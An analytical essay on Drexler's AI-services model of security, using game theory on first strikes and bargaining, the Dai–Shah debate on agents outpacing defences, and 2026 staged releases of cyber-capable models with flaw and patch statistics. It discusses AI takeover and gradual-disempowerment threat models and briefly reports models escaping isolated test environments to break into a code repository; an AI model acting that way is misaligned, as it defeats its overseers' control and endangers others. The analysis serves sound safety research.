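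Verification is difficult because states won't reveal their military secrets. Drexler proposes structured transparency, which he describes in *Security without Dystopia* (2024) as a way to avoid choosing between invasive surveillance and vulnerability. The parties negotiate what each may learn about the other, and the system keeps the rest secret. For instance, an AI inspector might count the missiles in a depot, report only whether the number exceeds an agreed limit, and then delete its records. Other tools include automated redaction, limits on how often someone may ask for information, and locks that open only with permission from several parties.

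Drexler draws on a 1978 article by the political scientist Robert Jervis, who held that the security dilemma is worst when attack has the advantage and states can't tell defensive weapons from offensive ones, and mildest when defence has the advantage and states can tell the difference. Drexler thinks AI could move the world from the first situation to the second, because mass deployment would strengthen defence and verification would show which weapons were defensive.

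Drexler argues in *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* (2025) that even states hoping to win an AI race have reason to accept this, because none of them can be confident of winning. They don't know how fast AI will advance, what their rivals have developed in secret, or how a war between two AI-equipped armies would go. They may not know who has already broken into their own systems. He cites Volt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking operation that had been inside critical American infrastructure for years before its discovery in 2023. And if one side did become confident of winning, the other might see a threat to its existence and resort to nuclear weapons.

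Drexler proposes a "late pivot", in which governments keep competing for now but prepare plans for a rapid change of course. In his scenario, analysts first study defensive systems and hold unofficial talks with their counterparts abroad. Growing uncertainty then forces leaders to reconsider, and workable plans are ready. Governments switch factories and expertise from the arms race to producing defences, while verification gives both sides enough confidence to continue. He thinks the change might take years, or in some realistic scenarios only months.

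The order in which the necessary technologies arrive could be a problem for this plan. Drexler expects provably secure software to come first, because AI is already good at programming and proving theorems. Structured transparency follows because it needs trustworthy software. Next come greatly expanded manufacturing and then the rapid design and deployment of new systems. Overwhelming defences come last because they depend on everything before them. On this account, states will be able to mass-produce weapons before they have the defences. The verification plan would therefore have to work during the most dangerous part of the transition, with much less protection to fall back on than the finished system would provide.

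### Pressure to cooperate

Drexler's *Coercive Cooperation* gives a table of payoffs for two great powers, each of which can cooperate on defence or seek domination.

| | B cooperates | B seeks domination |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 95 for each | −100 for A, +100 for B |
| **A seeks domination** | +100 for A, −100 for B | +100 or −100 for each, with great uncertainty |

He argues that the main obstacle to cooperation is that people don't believe defensive stability is possible. He thinks rational states would choose it if they believed it was possible and had confidence in each other.

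The payoffs alone don't support this. If B cooperates, A gets 100 by seeking domination and 95 by cooperating. If B seeks domination, A loses 100 by cooperating but has some chance of winning if it seeks domination too. A therefore does better by seeking domination in both cases, and so does B, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. The argument depends almost entirely on Drexler's condition of mutual confidence.

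Verification could supply some of that confidence. Suppose a state caught seeking domination ends up in an arms race worth zero to it on average. A secret attempt is then a bad bet if the chance of discovery is above 5%, since it risks 95 points to gain five more. This removes the incentive to cheat for gain, but a state may still cheat out of fear, because it can lose 100 if it cooperates honestly and its rival cheats without getting caught. It therefore needs defences that would hold even then.

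Drexler's title refers to pressure that one state might put on another for the benefit of both. He borrows the economist Thomas Schelling's distinction between threats and warnings. Someone making a threat promises a punishment they might prefer not to carry out, while someone giving a warning describes what would happen anyway. Drexler prefers warnings because the dangers of an arms race are real. He adds that a state that understands mutual security and still rejects it signals possible hostile intent. But a state might also refuse because it doubts the defences will work, and its rival could easily mistake that doubt for hostility. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, likewise looks for an alternative to threats of preventive war, and emphasises mutual restraint and resilience.

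Drexler's confidence that defence is possible rests on what he calls a simple truism: "Advanced AI resources, properly positioned, can thwart anything." Even if nobody could stop an engineered pandemic once it had started, he writes, AI systems could monitor gene synthesis everywhere and intervene before anyone made the organism. He admits that this much power to intervene "immediately suggests dystopian prospects". The systems would also have to operate inside rival states, and a government that is planning an attack has strong reason to keep them out.

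## The third position: rivals with equal services may still attack each other

Critics of the services model think that rivals might go to war even if they had equally good services, equal resources and equal warning of each other's moves. One early critic asked what would happen if every side learned from its planning service that whoever struck first was certain to win. The critic thought the only way out might be for a single power, human or artificial, to dominate the world and so stop anyone else from doing the same, an outcome Drexler had hoped to avoid. In a milder version, the victim could still defeat the attacker, but only by dominating the world for a while.

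The same critic doubted that rivals could agree on which acts deterrence should prevent. Everyone recognises an invasion, but services make many smaller hostile acts possible, and some look much like ordinary competition.

Political scientists studied both problems long before anyone applied them to AI.

### A game between two rivals

Two states, A and B, each choose whether to hold back or strike, and neither sees the other's choice in time to react. If both hold back, each gets 10 points of benefit. If both strike, each gets 3. If only one strikes, it gets 8 and its victim gets nothing. These numbers are invented to represent two states that both prefer peace to any other outcome.

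Peace still depends on trust. Suppose A thinks B will hold back with probability q. If A holds back, it expects 10q points, because it gets 10 if B holds back too and nothing if B strikes. If A strikes, it expects 8q + 3(1 − q), or 3 + 5q. Holding back is better only if q is above 0.6. A state that is 55% sure its rival will hold back should therefore strike, even though it would prefer peace, and its rival can reason the same way.

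Rousseau's stag hunt has this structure, and *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) applies it to states. If all the hunters stay at their posts, they catch a stag and eat well, but if one runs after a rabbit, he ruins the hunt for the others. Every hunter prefers stag, but one may still leave because he suspects that another doesn't understand the plan or can't resist a rabbit. If he says so, the others start to suspect him. States have a further problem, because a government that sincerely wants peace can't bind its successors.

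Now suppose the lone striker gets 12 points, perhaps because its services can disable the victim's forces before they respond. A does better by striking whatever B does. It gets 12 instead of 10 if B holds back, and 3 instead of nothing if B strikes, so even perfect trust doesn't remove the incentive to strike. This is a prisoner's dilemma, like Drexler's own payoff table for two great powers.

Defensive services can change the game again. Suppose they cut the payoff for striking alone to 6 and leave the victim with 4. A now does better by holding back, whatever B does. A gets 10 instead of 6 if B holds back, and 4 instead of 3 if B strikes.

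| What defences achieve | Lone striker gets | Victim gets | When holding back is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little, but striking first gains less than peace | 8 | 0 | If the rival will hold back with a probability above 60% |
| Little, and striking first gains more than peace | 12 | 0 | Never |
| They protect the victim and reduce the prize | 6 | 4 | Always |
| They protect the victim but leave the prize | 12 | 4 | If the rival will hold back with a probability below 33% |

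The victim in the third row still loses 6 of its 10 points, so these defences are far from perfect. They only have to make an attack a bad choice, which is much easier than stopping every attack. The game supports the second position to that extent. The last row, however, shows that if defences help the victim survive but leave the attacker's prize intact, a state gains by striking a rival it considers peaceful.

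Protecting the victim is still very important. Jervis thinks fear of being exploited is the strongest driver of the security dilemma. He compares Britain and Austria after the Napoleonic Wars. Britain was an island with a stable government, so it could wait until an aggressor had made its intentions clear. Austria had strong neighbours and might have been in grave danger by then, so it claimed a right to interfere early in other countries' affairs. A state that can survive being cheated can wait to see what its rival does before choosing, so it does not need to strike out of fear.

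### Why equal rivals can't simply make a deal

The two sides can't bargain in the game, but real states can. As Fearon argued in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), war always involves losses, so there should be some peaceful settlement that both sides prefer to fighting. A good explanation of war has to include why they don't reach it.

One of his answers is that they may be unable to commit to it. He imagines two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather live in peace than face an open gunfight. Both would gain from a deal to leave each other alone, but without a sheriff to enforce it, neither can rely on the other to keep it. The threat of later retaliation doesn't help either, because the one who was betrayed would be dead.

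Suppose two states, A and B, divide something worth 1, and A's share is *x*. A wins a war with probability *p_f* if A attacks first and *p_s* if B does. War does damage worth *c_A* to A and *c_B* to B. A has no reason to attack if *x* is at least *p_f* − *c_A*, and B has none if *x* is at most *p_s* + *c_B*. A division that satisfies both conditions exists only if the advantage of attacking first, *p_f* − *p_s*, is no larger than the combined damage from war, *c_A* + *c_B*.

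Two equal states, A and B, would each lose the equivalent of 15% of what they are dividing if they fought. If attacking first gives no advantage, each has a 50% chance of winning, and any division that gives A between 35% and 65% will hold. If the attacker has a 60% chance, A's share must be between 45% and 55%. If the attacker has a 70% chance, each side can expect 55% from attacking, so keeping both at peace would take 110% and no division will hold.

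Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, explains why the two states' equal strength in this example doesn't remove the danger of war. A state that keeps negotiating gives its rival the chance to strike first, which shifts power to the rival for as long as the chance lasts. Powell shows that large, rapid shifts in power also cause preventive wars, in which a state attacks because it expects to be weaker later. The shift in an ordinary preventive war might come from economic growth, but between equals with a strong first-strike advantage, waiting is enough to cause it.

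In Powell's version, war destroys a fraction *d* of everything at stake, and attacking first raises a state's chance of winning by *f*. Patient states cannot sustain any peaceful division if 2*f*(1 − *d*) is greater than *d*. For equal rivals, this gives a limit on how much attacking first can help before peace breaks down.

| Share of everything that war destroys | Attacker's chance of winning above which no peace holds |
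|---|---|
| 5% | 53% |
| 20% | 62.5% |
| One third | 75% |
| Half | No such chance, since even certain victory isn't enough |

The last row qualifies the critic's thought experiment. An attacker certain to win a war that destroys half of everything ends up with half, the same as it would get from an equal peace. To be worthwhile, a first strike must destroy little as well as be likely to succeed. AI services that could disable an enemy's forces while leaving its cities and factories intact would threaten peace much more than new ways to destroy the cities and factories.

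The essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's theory to the AI race. It claims that commitment problems, and to a lesser extent secrecy, create a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one state develops superintelligence. That state would soon be stronger than its rivals, so the danger depends partly on how long they remain equally strong.

### Doubts about wars of pure pre-emption

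Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages often cause wars by themselves. The standard example of such a war is 1914. In Jervis's account, both sides believed that whoever moved first could push deep enough into enemy territory to disrupt mobilisation and gain an overwhelming advantage. They were wrong, because trenches and machine guns strongly favoured the defence. If they had known this, he writes, they would have rushed for their own trenches instead of the enemy's land.

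Fearon replies that Europe's leaders had lived at peace with the same military technology before July 1914 and had not concluded that one side would always want to attack. They began to worry about moving first only late in the crisis, and striking first also had political disadvantages. He thinks it more plausible that first-strike advantages make other causes of war worse by leaving less room for a deal.

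Fearon also notes that "offensive advantage" can mean different things. If it means only that attacking costs less than defending, it leaves less room for a deal but creates no commitment problem. If it means that wars are more likely to end in total victory or total defeat, it may even make war less likely, because leaders who care most about survival won't want to take the risk.

His point about 1914 is a good reason not to assume that a strong first strike makes war inevitable. It is less reassuring about AI services, which may change much faster than armies did then, so years of peace with earlier services would be weak evidence about the incentives that new ones create. The generals of 1914 also overestimated the value of attack, and a planning service that did the same could do as much harm as one that correctly found an advantage in attacking.

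Fearon finds it far-fetched that two states that both prefer peace would fail to coordinate on it, since they could just talk. This objection applies to the first version of the game, but there A benefits if B holds back, whether or not A plans to strike. A gets 10 points instead of 0 if it holds back too, and 8 instead of 3 if it strikes. A would therefore promise peace either way, so B learns little from the promise. B would learn more from inspections or visible changes to A's forces.

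Military secrecy makes such evidence hard to provide. Before the war of 1904, Japan couldn't convince Russia of how strong it was. The Russians had no reason to believe an announcement, and explaining how Japan planned to win might have ruined the plan. A state whose services find flaws in a rival's computers would face the same difficulty. To prove it could break in, it would have to reveal something about the flaw, and the rival could then repair it. Two equal states might therefore never find out that they are equal.

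More openness doesn't always bring peace either. Powell points out that Britain became more willing to fight as it learned more about Hitler. After Germany occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia in 1939, British leaders grew increasingly confident that he wanted more than they were willing to concede. Verification can calm rivals who wrongly fear each other, but it can also confirm that one side's fears are justified.

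### Defences that make a first strike more attractive

In the game, defence only changes the payoffs. A real defence also has to survive the opening attack, and depending on the order of events, it can create an incentive to strike.

Jervis separates two questions that people often combine when they ask whether defence has the advantage. The first, which mainly affects arms races, is whether a state has to spend more or less than a dollar to offset each dollar its rival spends on offensive forces. The second, which affects what happens in a crisis, is whether, given the forces both sides already have, it is better to attack or to wait.

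Suppose that two states, A and B, each have 1,000 missiles and defences that can stop 200. If A fires everything, 800 missiles get through. If each of those destroys one of B's missiles, B has only 200 left, and A's defences can stop them all. Defences too weak to stop a first strike can therefore still stop the retaliation. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missile defences, partly because of this kind of reasoning.

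Drexler's proposal to deploy defences in overwhelming numbers would solve this problem once each side could stop all 1,000 missiles. The danger is greatest while the defences can stop only some of them, so the build-up would need careful planning. For example, each side could protect its ability to retaliate before it protects its cities.

Powell adds that a state may prefer to fight if maintaining, year after year, the forces that deter an attack costs more than trying to remove the threat. Cheap production would weaken this motive, unless attack also became cheaper.

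The game also gives each state a single set of payoffs, as if everyone in it gained or lost together. In another of Powell's models, both countries as a whole are better off at peace, but a war would improve the ruling faction's chances of staying in power. The faction may then choose war to get a larger share of a smaller total. Better national defences would help only if they also made the faction expect to do worse from war than from peace.

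### Where competition turns into aggression

Deterrence works only if a state knows which acts will bring punishment. The critic who raised this problem suggested sorting hostile acts by how much damage they do, from a slight disturbance to destruction, and by how widely they spread, from one person to the whole world. But this doesn't establish how damaging or widespread an act must be before it brings punishment.

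Governments have long had trouble with this even for physical objects. Jervis quotes a 1903 British army memorandum about railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Its author thought a British railway would give Britain a considerable defensive advantage, and a Russian one would give Russia a considerable offensive advantage. He didn't mention that both sides could choose not to build one.

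States also tend to widen what they regard as self-defence. After Britain took India, it wanted to protect the sea routes there, so it would not let rivals threaten South Africa and, later, Egypt. The British statesman Arthur Balfour complained that every few years he found a new area that Britain had to guard because it supposedly protected the gateways of India, and that these gateways kept getting further from India. In 1799, France went on the offensive to protect its republic and satellites from invasion, which endangered its neighbours even if its motives were defensive.

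AI services would lead to many acts that could be hostile or fairly ordinary, depending on their purpose and on what came next. A government might study the weaknesses of a rival's power grid so that it could respond to blackmail, and the rival would see this as preparation for an attack. It might fund millions of personalised political messages abroad and call this public diplomacy. It might also help a friendly company take over a rival's suppliers.

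A determined rival can exploit this uncertainty by taking small steps. Powell describes a model by Fearon in which one state keeps demanding territory from another and grows stronger with each gain. Each demand is just small enough that the victim does no better by fighting, so the victim gives way. War never breaks out as long as small losses cause only small changes in power, but it can if losing a single place, such as a mountain pass, changes the balance abruptly. Powell finds that if war destroys a fixed share of everything, the change in power has to be fairly large to guarantee a fight.

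Deterrence could therefore prevent war in this model while one side steadily grew weaker relative to the other. The rival might not believe a threat of war over the first small step, but a victim that waited for a step that clearly justified war might already be much weaker by then.

Rivals could reduce the problem by agreeing on a short list of acts that they would all treat as attacks, such as interfering with the control of nuclear weapons. They would need to detect those acts and tell who was responsible. Such an agreement would leave most hostile acts undeterred, but it could prevent some of the worst outcomes.

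### Losing control without an attack

Rivals can also do lasting harm without attacking anyone. Drexler himself notes that game theory does not guarantee a good result when rational agents interact. They may reach one outcome when another would have been better for some of them and worse for nobody.

AI safety researcher Andrew Critch described an extreme case in his 2021 essay *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like*. In his story, companies buy software that recommends more profitable decisions, and gradually let it replace their managers. The most automated companies can make deals fastest, so they prosper and increasingly do business with each other. Eventually, people can no longer tell whether this network of companies serves them, and they can't stop it. Its industries slowly use up things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water.

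None of the companies has to want this. Critch emphasises that replacing any one of them wouldn't help much, because competition would push another into the same role. The two-player game fits the story if the choice to strike is replaced by the choice to drop human review of decisions. A company gains customers if it alone drops review and loses customers if it alone keeps it, so both drop it even if both would be better off if both kept it. Defensive services don't help, because there is no attack to block.

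*Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, extends the argument from companies to whole societies. Economies, cultures and states serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because they need people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI does more of this work, institutions will have less reason to look after human interests. Kulveit and colleagues expect a loss of human influence in one area to worsen losses in others, as when companies that no longer need many workers use their wealth to shape the law. People could lose control permanently without a machine or a rival seizing it at any single moment.

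An owner who saw the danger could order the company's obedient services to slow down, or ask them for a better plan, but a company that slowed down alone might go out of business. A government can solve this for companies within its borders by imposing the same rule on all of them, as it does with workplace safety. No authority can do so for rival states, each of which may fear that keeping people involved will make it weaker.

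It is uncertain whether institutions abandon people they don't need. Governments that live on oil revenue depend less on taxing their citizens, and many of them are unaccountable. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. That suggests strong institutions can survive a loss of economic leverage by citizens, although Norway still needs its people for nearly everything else. The full process that Critch and Kulveit describe has no precedent, so the case for it relies on reasoning about incentives.

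### Shared gains, slow strategy and the nuclear peace

Defenders of the services model can reply that AI will make peace much more valuable. In the version of the game where a lone striker gets 12 points and its victim nothing, suppose that abundance raises the value of peace from 10 points to 20. Striking was always the better choice at 10 points, but holding back is now better if the chance that the rival also holds back is above 27%.

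This works only if the striker can't seize the new wealth. If a successful strike became worth 24, the prisoner's dilemma would return. If, as Drexler argues, extra wealth matters less to those who already have a lot, a strike is less likely to be worth that much. But the fear of getting nothing would remain, so some trust is still necessary.

Another reply is that leaders will have time to check a service's advice and speak to their rivals before they act, if Drexler is right that strategy will stay slow enough for people to keep up with.

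But how much time leaders have to plan strategy depends partly on whether attack or defence is stronger. When attack is stronger, according to Jervis, a state can't wait for clear evidence that its rival is arming, and even a rich state may lose before its factories can help. When defence is stronger, a state that fears an attack can prepare to meet it, and its leaders have time to think largely because a surprise attack can't ruin them. Drexler's point about strategy is therefore a reason to think peace more likely if the world is well defended, but it isn't evidence that the world will be.

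The nuclear peace is the best evidence that hostile rivals can refrain from attacking each other. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, and no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since. Nuclear deterrence works without protecting anyone from the weapons, because enough of them would survive a first strike to destroy the attacker too. In the game, such retaliation reduces the lone striker's payoff from 12 points to roughly zero.

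The near misses are less comforting. In November 1979, American warning computers showed a large Soviet missile attack because a training scenario had got into the live system. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more missiles. In both cases people had a few minutes to question the warning, and automated responses could remove that time.

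The record also can't show that the yearly risk is very low. If each year since 1949 had independently carried a 1% chance of nuclear war, the chance of reaching 2026 without one would still have been about 46%. At 2% a year, it would have been about 21%.

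## Whether defenders get time to prepare

Drexler's plan for a secure world depends on defenders having time to prepare unopposed. Wei Dai couldn't see where that time would come from, and his exchange with Rohin Shah is still the most careful discussion of the question.

### Wei Dai's objection

Drexler proposes the defensive services in section 32 of his report, where he says that superintelligent-level services can exist before general agents do. Dai objected that "can exist before" is too weak. Defenders need the services to actually arrive first, and early enough to build defenses with them.

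He asked why nobody would assemble an agent out of existing services, or hire services to design one, as soon as that became possible. If services can do nearly anything, they can also design an agent, so agents would appear at almost the same time as the services meant to guard against them.

Dai's objection was about agents, but it applies at least as well to weapons. A service that can design a defence against a new kind of drone can probably design the drone too, and a principal who wants the drone has no reason to wait until the defence is ready.

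Shah first answered on Drexler's behalf that people would have little reason to build an agent, because services could do any task that an agent could. Shah didn't believe this himself. Dai replied that the chance to take over the world before the defences were ready would be a compelling reason for many people. Shah supposed Drexler would say that such an attempt would fail, because one agent wouldn't be much more capable than all the existing services combined. Shah added that people might also try to take over the world using services alone, and that this might succeed. He read Drexler's argument as covering only accidents with agents, not malicious use.

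If Shah is right about that, Drexler was not arguing in section 32 that defenders would have time to prepare against human adversaries. His reason for expecting a delay concerns AI agents.

Dai didn't accept the rest of Shah's reading. He said that if agents were no stronger than services, Drexler could have described how ordinary police and armies would work in a world of services and added that they could deal with agents too. Drexler had instead proposed a very large special effort, which Dai thought made sense only if agents were especially dangerous and arrived late. Dai's best guess was that Drexler expected them late because of the view, mentioned in the report, that general agents, unlike services, are widely thought to need conceptual breakthroughs.

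Shah argued for this on the grounds that existing methods produced systems that optimise over a limited period, and it was unclear how to use them to build one that pursues very long-term goals. Dai replied that it was also unclear how to do many other things that a complete set of services would require, and asked why this particular breakthrough should come last. Shah shared the intuition that it was harder in some more fundamental way, but didn't really know why. He suggested that machine learning was good at learning tasks and bad at explicit reasoning, and that engineers like to combine parts they understand, which suits services better than very long-term planning.

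Dai then asked whether it was fair to call this an "important crux" of the disagreement, and one that Drexler had failed to argue for convincingly. Shah agreed that it was an important crux and that Drexler's arguments weren't strong enough to persuade everyone. He still thought Drexler had offered arguments for it, though in unfamiliar vocabulary.

### A planner with an internet connection

Dai asked where those arguments were, and Shah listed several sections of the report. Dai found that in most of them Drexler argues only that agents won't come before services, which is compatible with both arriving together. The exception was section 13, where Drexler says that an agent is more complex because developers must integrate everything into a single autonomous, self-modifying system. Dai didn't see why that should add much complexity, since somebody could connect a service that makes plans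 to one that carries them out, and give the pair internet access so they could call on other services as needed.

Shah thought Drexler wouldn't count a planner combined with an executor as an AGI agent. As Shah understood it, Drexler uses that term for a system that developers have optimised as a whole, so that all its intelligence serves one long-term goal. What the planner and executor do would instead depend on what somebody asked the planner for. Shah conceded that this setup didn't clearly solve any major problem, but he thought it made more safety measures possible. For instance, people could inspect the plan before the executor acted on it, or check it against a model of what humans approve of.

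As in Dai's cancer example, though, an adversary can leave out such checks. Whether Dai's combination counts as an "agent" matters little for security if it can pursue a harmful goal in the world when somebody gives it one.

### Who gets there first

Peter McCluskey, who reviewed Drexler's report and joined the same discussion, saw another way defenders might get time to prepare. He came to think Drexler imagined that senior decision-makers would have planning services with broad and dangerous abilities, and would restrict everyone else's access to them. Defenders could then prepare even if agents were easy to build, because the people who wanted to build one couldn't get the services they needed.

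Defenders will get time to prepare only if fairly responsible organisations develop the full range of services well before anyone else has something equally powerful. McCluskey considered that plausible, but also one of the weakest parts of Drexler's analysis. He would have been more confident if human-level AI needed very expensive hardware, since large and cautious institutions would then probably build it first. But Drexler estimates that a machine costing about $150,000 in 2017 may already have exceeded the basic computing capacity of a human brain. A poorly funded start-up or a lone programmer might be able to build human-level AI with such a machine, and McCluskey thought they would be more tempted than a large company to risk building an agent. He had some hope that the work would need too many components for a small group, but didn't like relying on that.

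He also presumed that publicly available services wouldn't be powerful enough to combine into a dangerous agent. Combining a self-driving car, a translator, an aircraft designer and a theorem prover didn't sound dangerous to him. He admitted that his evidence was a few minutes spent looking for risks without finding any.

McCluskey was around 50% confident that Drexler's services model, plus normal vigilance by developers, would be enough to avoid a global catastrophe from AI. The figure is a personal judgement, and it covers more than whether defenders get time to prepare. It is fairly low, given that McCluskey thought the services model was better grounded in real software practice than its main rival.

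### The predicted order and the actual one

In 2023, after large language models had become widespread, Drexler commented on most sections of his report. He thought its general picture had held up well. But he granted that, judging by language models, general agents might be "more directly accessible than previously thought", and he still thought people would probably develop them.

Drexler also wrote that language models had significantly, though not decisively, undercut section 13's argument about complexity, because they show how one system can have very broad abilities. Dai had found an argument for a delay only in that section. Drexler left section 32 out of the update, along with others he considered off topic or too broad to summarise, so he didn't say whether he still expected a period of unopposed preparation.

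By 2026 agents were in everyday use, including in defence. OpenAI titled the launch post for its newest security model *GPT‑6 Cyber: Advancing the frontier of aligned cybersecurity agents*. The web page for its security programme, *Daybreak*, advertises an "agentic defense loop" that runs from listing a customer's systems to proving that a repair has worked. Agents had also caused security incidents. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* reports that during the summer OpenAI models escaped from isolated test environments and broke into part of a major online repository of AI code.

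Drexler could reply, in line with *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, that these products only work on set tasks, so the agents section 32 warns about still don't exist and defenders are already in the period he described. But attackers are active in that period too. In 2025, spies used a task-focused agent to break into companies, and they needed no further breakthrough to do it. Defenders will get time to prepare unopposed only if the strongest systems are kept away from adversaries, as McCluskey thought.

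### Selected defenders go first

In 2026, two developers gave their strongest cyber capabilities to chosen defenders before, or instead of, the general public. This approach, often called staged release, is the closest thing so far to a small trial of Drexler's idea, though only in software security.

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, a programme for securing important software, on 7 April. About 50 partners received Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding flaws, and used it to scan their own code. Davison (2026), in *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach*, reports that the company expanded the programme in June, so the first partners had the model for about two months before others joined.

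Anthropic widened access much further on 6 October, when it merged Glasswing with another scheme and created three levels of access to its newer Mythos 5.1. According to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*, the level for defensive work is open to applications from security teams, operators of critical infrastructure, maintainers of open-source software and researchers who have reported flaws before. Only organisations can apply for the level that allows authorised attacks on a customer's systems. A small group that tests things like power grids and flight systems has the fewest restrictions.

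In August, OpenAI divided its Daybreak programme into a Blue and a Red tier and introduced GPT-5.6-Cyber for approved users only (TechRadar, *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*). Partners in the higher tier got the more powerful model, according to Moon (2026), *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model*. GPT-6 Astra, a general model, followed in early September. OpenAI had paused it a month earlier under its safety rules, according to Fadilpašić (2026), *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*.

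OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra trained for security research, to selected Daybreak Red customers on 5 November. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* names Mozilla, Palo Alto Networks and Cisco among the early users and says all approved Red customers would get access over the following weeks. OpenAI is also spending $1 billion on subsidised access for government agencies and providers of essential services with little money.

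OpenAI released its general model two months before the specialised one. Vetted defenders have a head start over other customers partly because Astra refuses some of the security work that GPT-6 Cyber will do. That head start lasts only as long as the refusals and identity checks work.

### What the defenders fixed

Glasswing's partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, and Anthropic's own scanning of open-source software found another 5,500 by October. More than 33,000 of the total are rated high or critical in severity.

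Repairs went more slowly. According to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti*, the partners and Anthropic had released a little over 9,300 patches by early October. That is about one patch for every 14 flaws. Even if each patch had fixed a different flaw rated high or critical, only 28% of those flaws would have been covered. However, one patch can repair several flaws, and partners had had less than three months to fix what they found at the end of July. The numbers also come from only 33 organisations.

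In open-source software, the delay comes after possible flaws are found, when people have to check and fix them. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview had flagged 23,019 possible flaws in 281 projects by 22 May. Outside security firms reviewed 1,900 of them and confirmed 1,726. Maintainers received 1,596 reports, which led to 97 fixes. Anthropic blames the delay on a shortage of people to check the findings.

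Mythos's severity ratings were a poor guide to which flaws to check first. Of eight flaws that Mythos rated critical and that later received an official identifier, only one kept that rating after independent scoring. In one downgraded case, the attacker would already have needed a privileged internal credential, which is hard to tell from the source code. Many of the unrepaired flaws are probably less dangerous than they first looked, but someone still has to check which ones.

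Anthropic keeps a public record of its open-source findings. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, counted 202 repaired flaws there in early September. By 2 November he had counted 217, about 4% of the 5,276 valid findings, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026). The record may be out of date, because Anthropic didn't update it between late May and early September.

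The partners did much better, since they were scanning code they controlled and could write and release a fix themselves. An open-source maintainer, often a volunteer, has to understand a stranger's report before writing a fix.

Mozilla had an easier time with Firefox. OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 unknown flaws in the browser that Mozilla rated high severity, and Mozilla had released fixes for many of them by the day after the model's launch, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026). The model had proposed some of the patches. Mozilla has paid engineers and can send an update to millions of users.

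Linux, which runs much of the world's computing, falls somewhere in between. In a search that cost about $1.2 million, OpenAI's system reproduced more than 1,700 flaws in the Linux kernel and showed that an intruder could use 948 of them to take full control of a machine. OpenAI sent the maintainers 304 critical findings with proposed patches. Mynavi News' *OpenAI、新型サイバーAI「GPT-6 Cyber」公開 Linuxの脆弱性1724件を発見* (2026) says OpenAI is reporting the rest in stages. The Vanguard USA, relying on another outlet, says instead that the owners had already received all the findings and patched the flaws.

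Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, wrote on 8 November that "Fixes are now coming in faster than the new reports", and added that this would be lovely if true. ITPro's *OpenAI says its new cyber-focused AI model found thousands of Linux kernel* quotes him and also cites Google analysts, who found that the number of flaws disclosed each month across the industry had more than doubled since January and that the number attackers exploited had risen similarly.

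### How soon others catch up

A developer can decide who uses its own model, but not what other developers release. Some release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run privately. Users can then remove the safeguards, and no company can monitor their use or cut off their access.

The research group Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open models were about four months behind the best closed ones. In July, the UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, estimated that two leading open models were four to seven months behind on cyber tasks. The institute's estimate is more useful here because it covers cyber skills specifically, but both estimates describe past models, and the gap could grow or shrink.

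If the institute's range applied to Mythos Preview, an open model of similar ability would have appeared between early August and early November 2026. For GPT-6 Cyber, the same range gives March to June 2027. Mynavi News reported in November that some security specialists expected open models to match the leading ones soon at finding flaws, which suggests that open models hadn't yet caught up.

Keeping a model private for a year therefore doesn't give defenders a year to prepare, because once somebody publishes a comparable model, an adversary with about a million dollars could run a search like OpenAI's and wouldn't have to report the results. A developer can shorten defenders' head start by releasing its model carelessly or letting somebody steal it, but can do little to lengthen it. A rival state with a strong model of its own might end it even sooner.

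### Exposed time

Whether a head start is long enough depends on how long repairs take. Suppose both clocks start on the day that defenders get access to a new model. The repair time, *R*, runs until a fix for a given flaw is in place, and so includes finding the flaw, checking it, reporting it, writing the fix and installing it. The head start, *H*, runs until adversaries have a comparable model. The flaw is then exposed for

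*E* = *R* − *H*

if that is positive, and otherwise for no time at all.

Anthropic's public record gives a rough lower limit for *R* in open-source software. Maintainers had received 1,596 reports by 22 May, and 217 fixes were on record by 2 November. Even if all 217 were for flaws in those reports, about 86% of the reports would still have had no recorded fix. (Leaving out all 245 findings that Anthropic had withdrawn by September lowers the share only to 84%.) By 2 November, nearly seven months had passed since the first partners got Mythos Preview, so *R* was at least that long for most of these flaws.

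| Repair time | Exposed time with a four-month head start | Exposed time with a seven-month head start |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | none | none |
| 7 months, roughly the minimum for most of these open-source flaws | 3 months | none |
| 12 months | 8 months | 5 months |
| 24 months | 20 months | 17 months |

The second row is the most favourable reading of the evidence, as if all the flaws had been fixed on the day of the count. At the recorded pace of 15 more fixes in about two months, most of the flaws will stay open far longer.

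The calculation leaves out some things that help defenders. An adversary with a comparable model won't necessarily find the same flaw, or manage to use it against a system that has other protections. Defenders also get a new head start with each new model. If they can repair what each model finds before open models reach that level, they stay ahead indefinitely, which is why Torvalds's remark would be encouraging if it held for other software. OpenAI considers automatic patch-writing essential for the same reason. It shortens one part of *R*, though a person must still check the patch and users must install it.

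Anyone who studies a published fix can see where the flaw was, so users who haven't installed it can lose their head start over attackers on the day it comes out.

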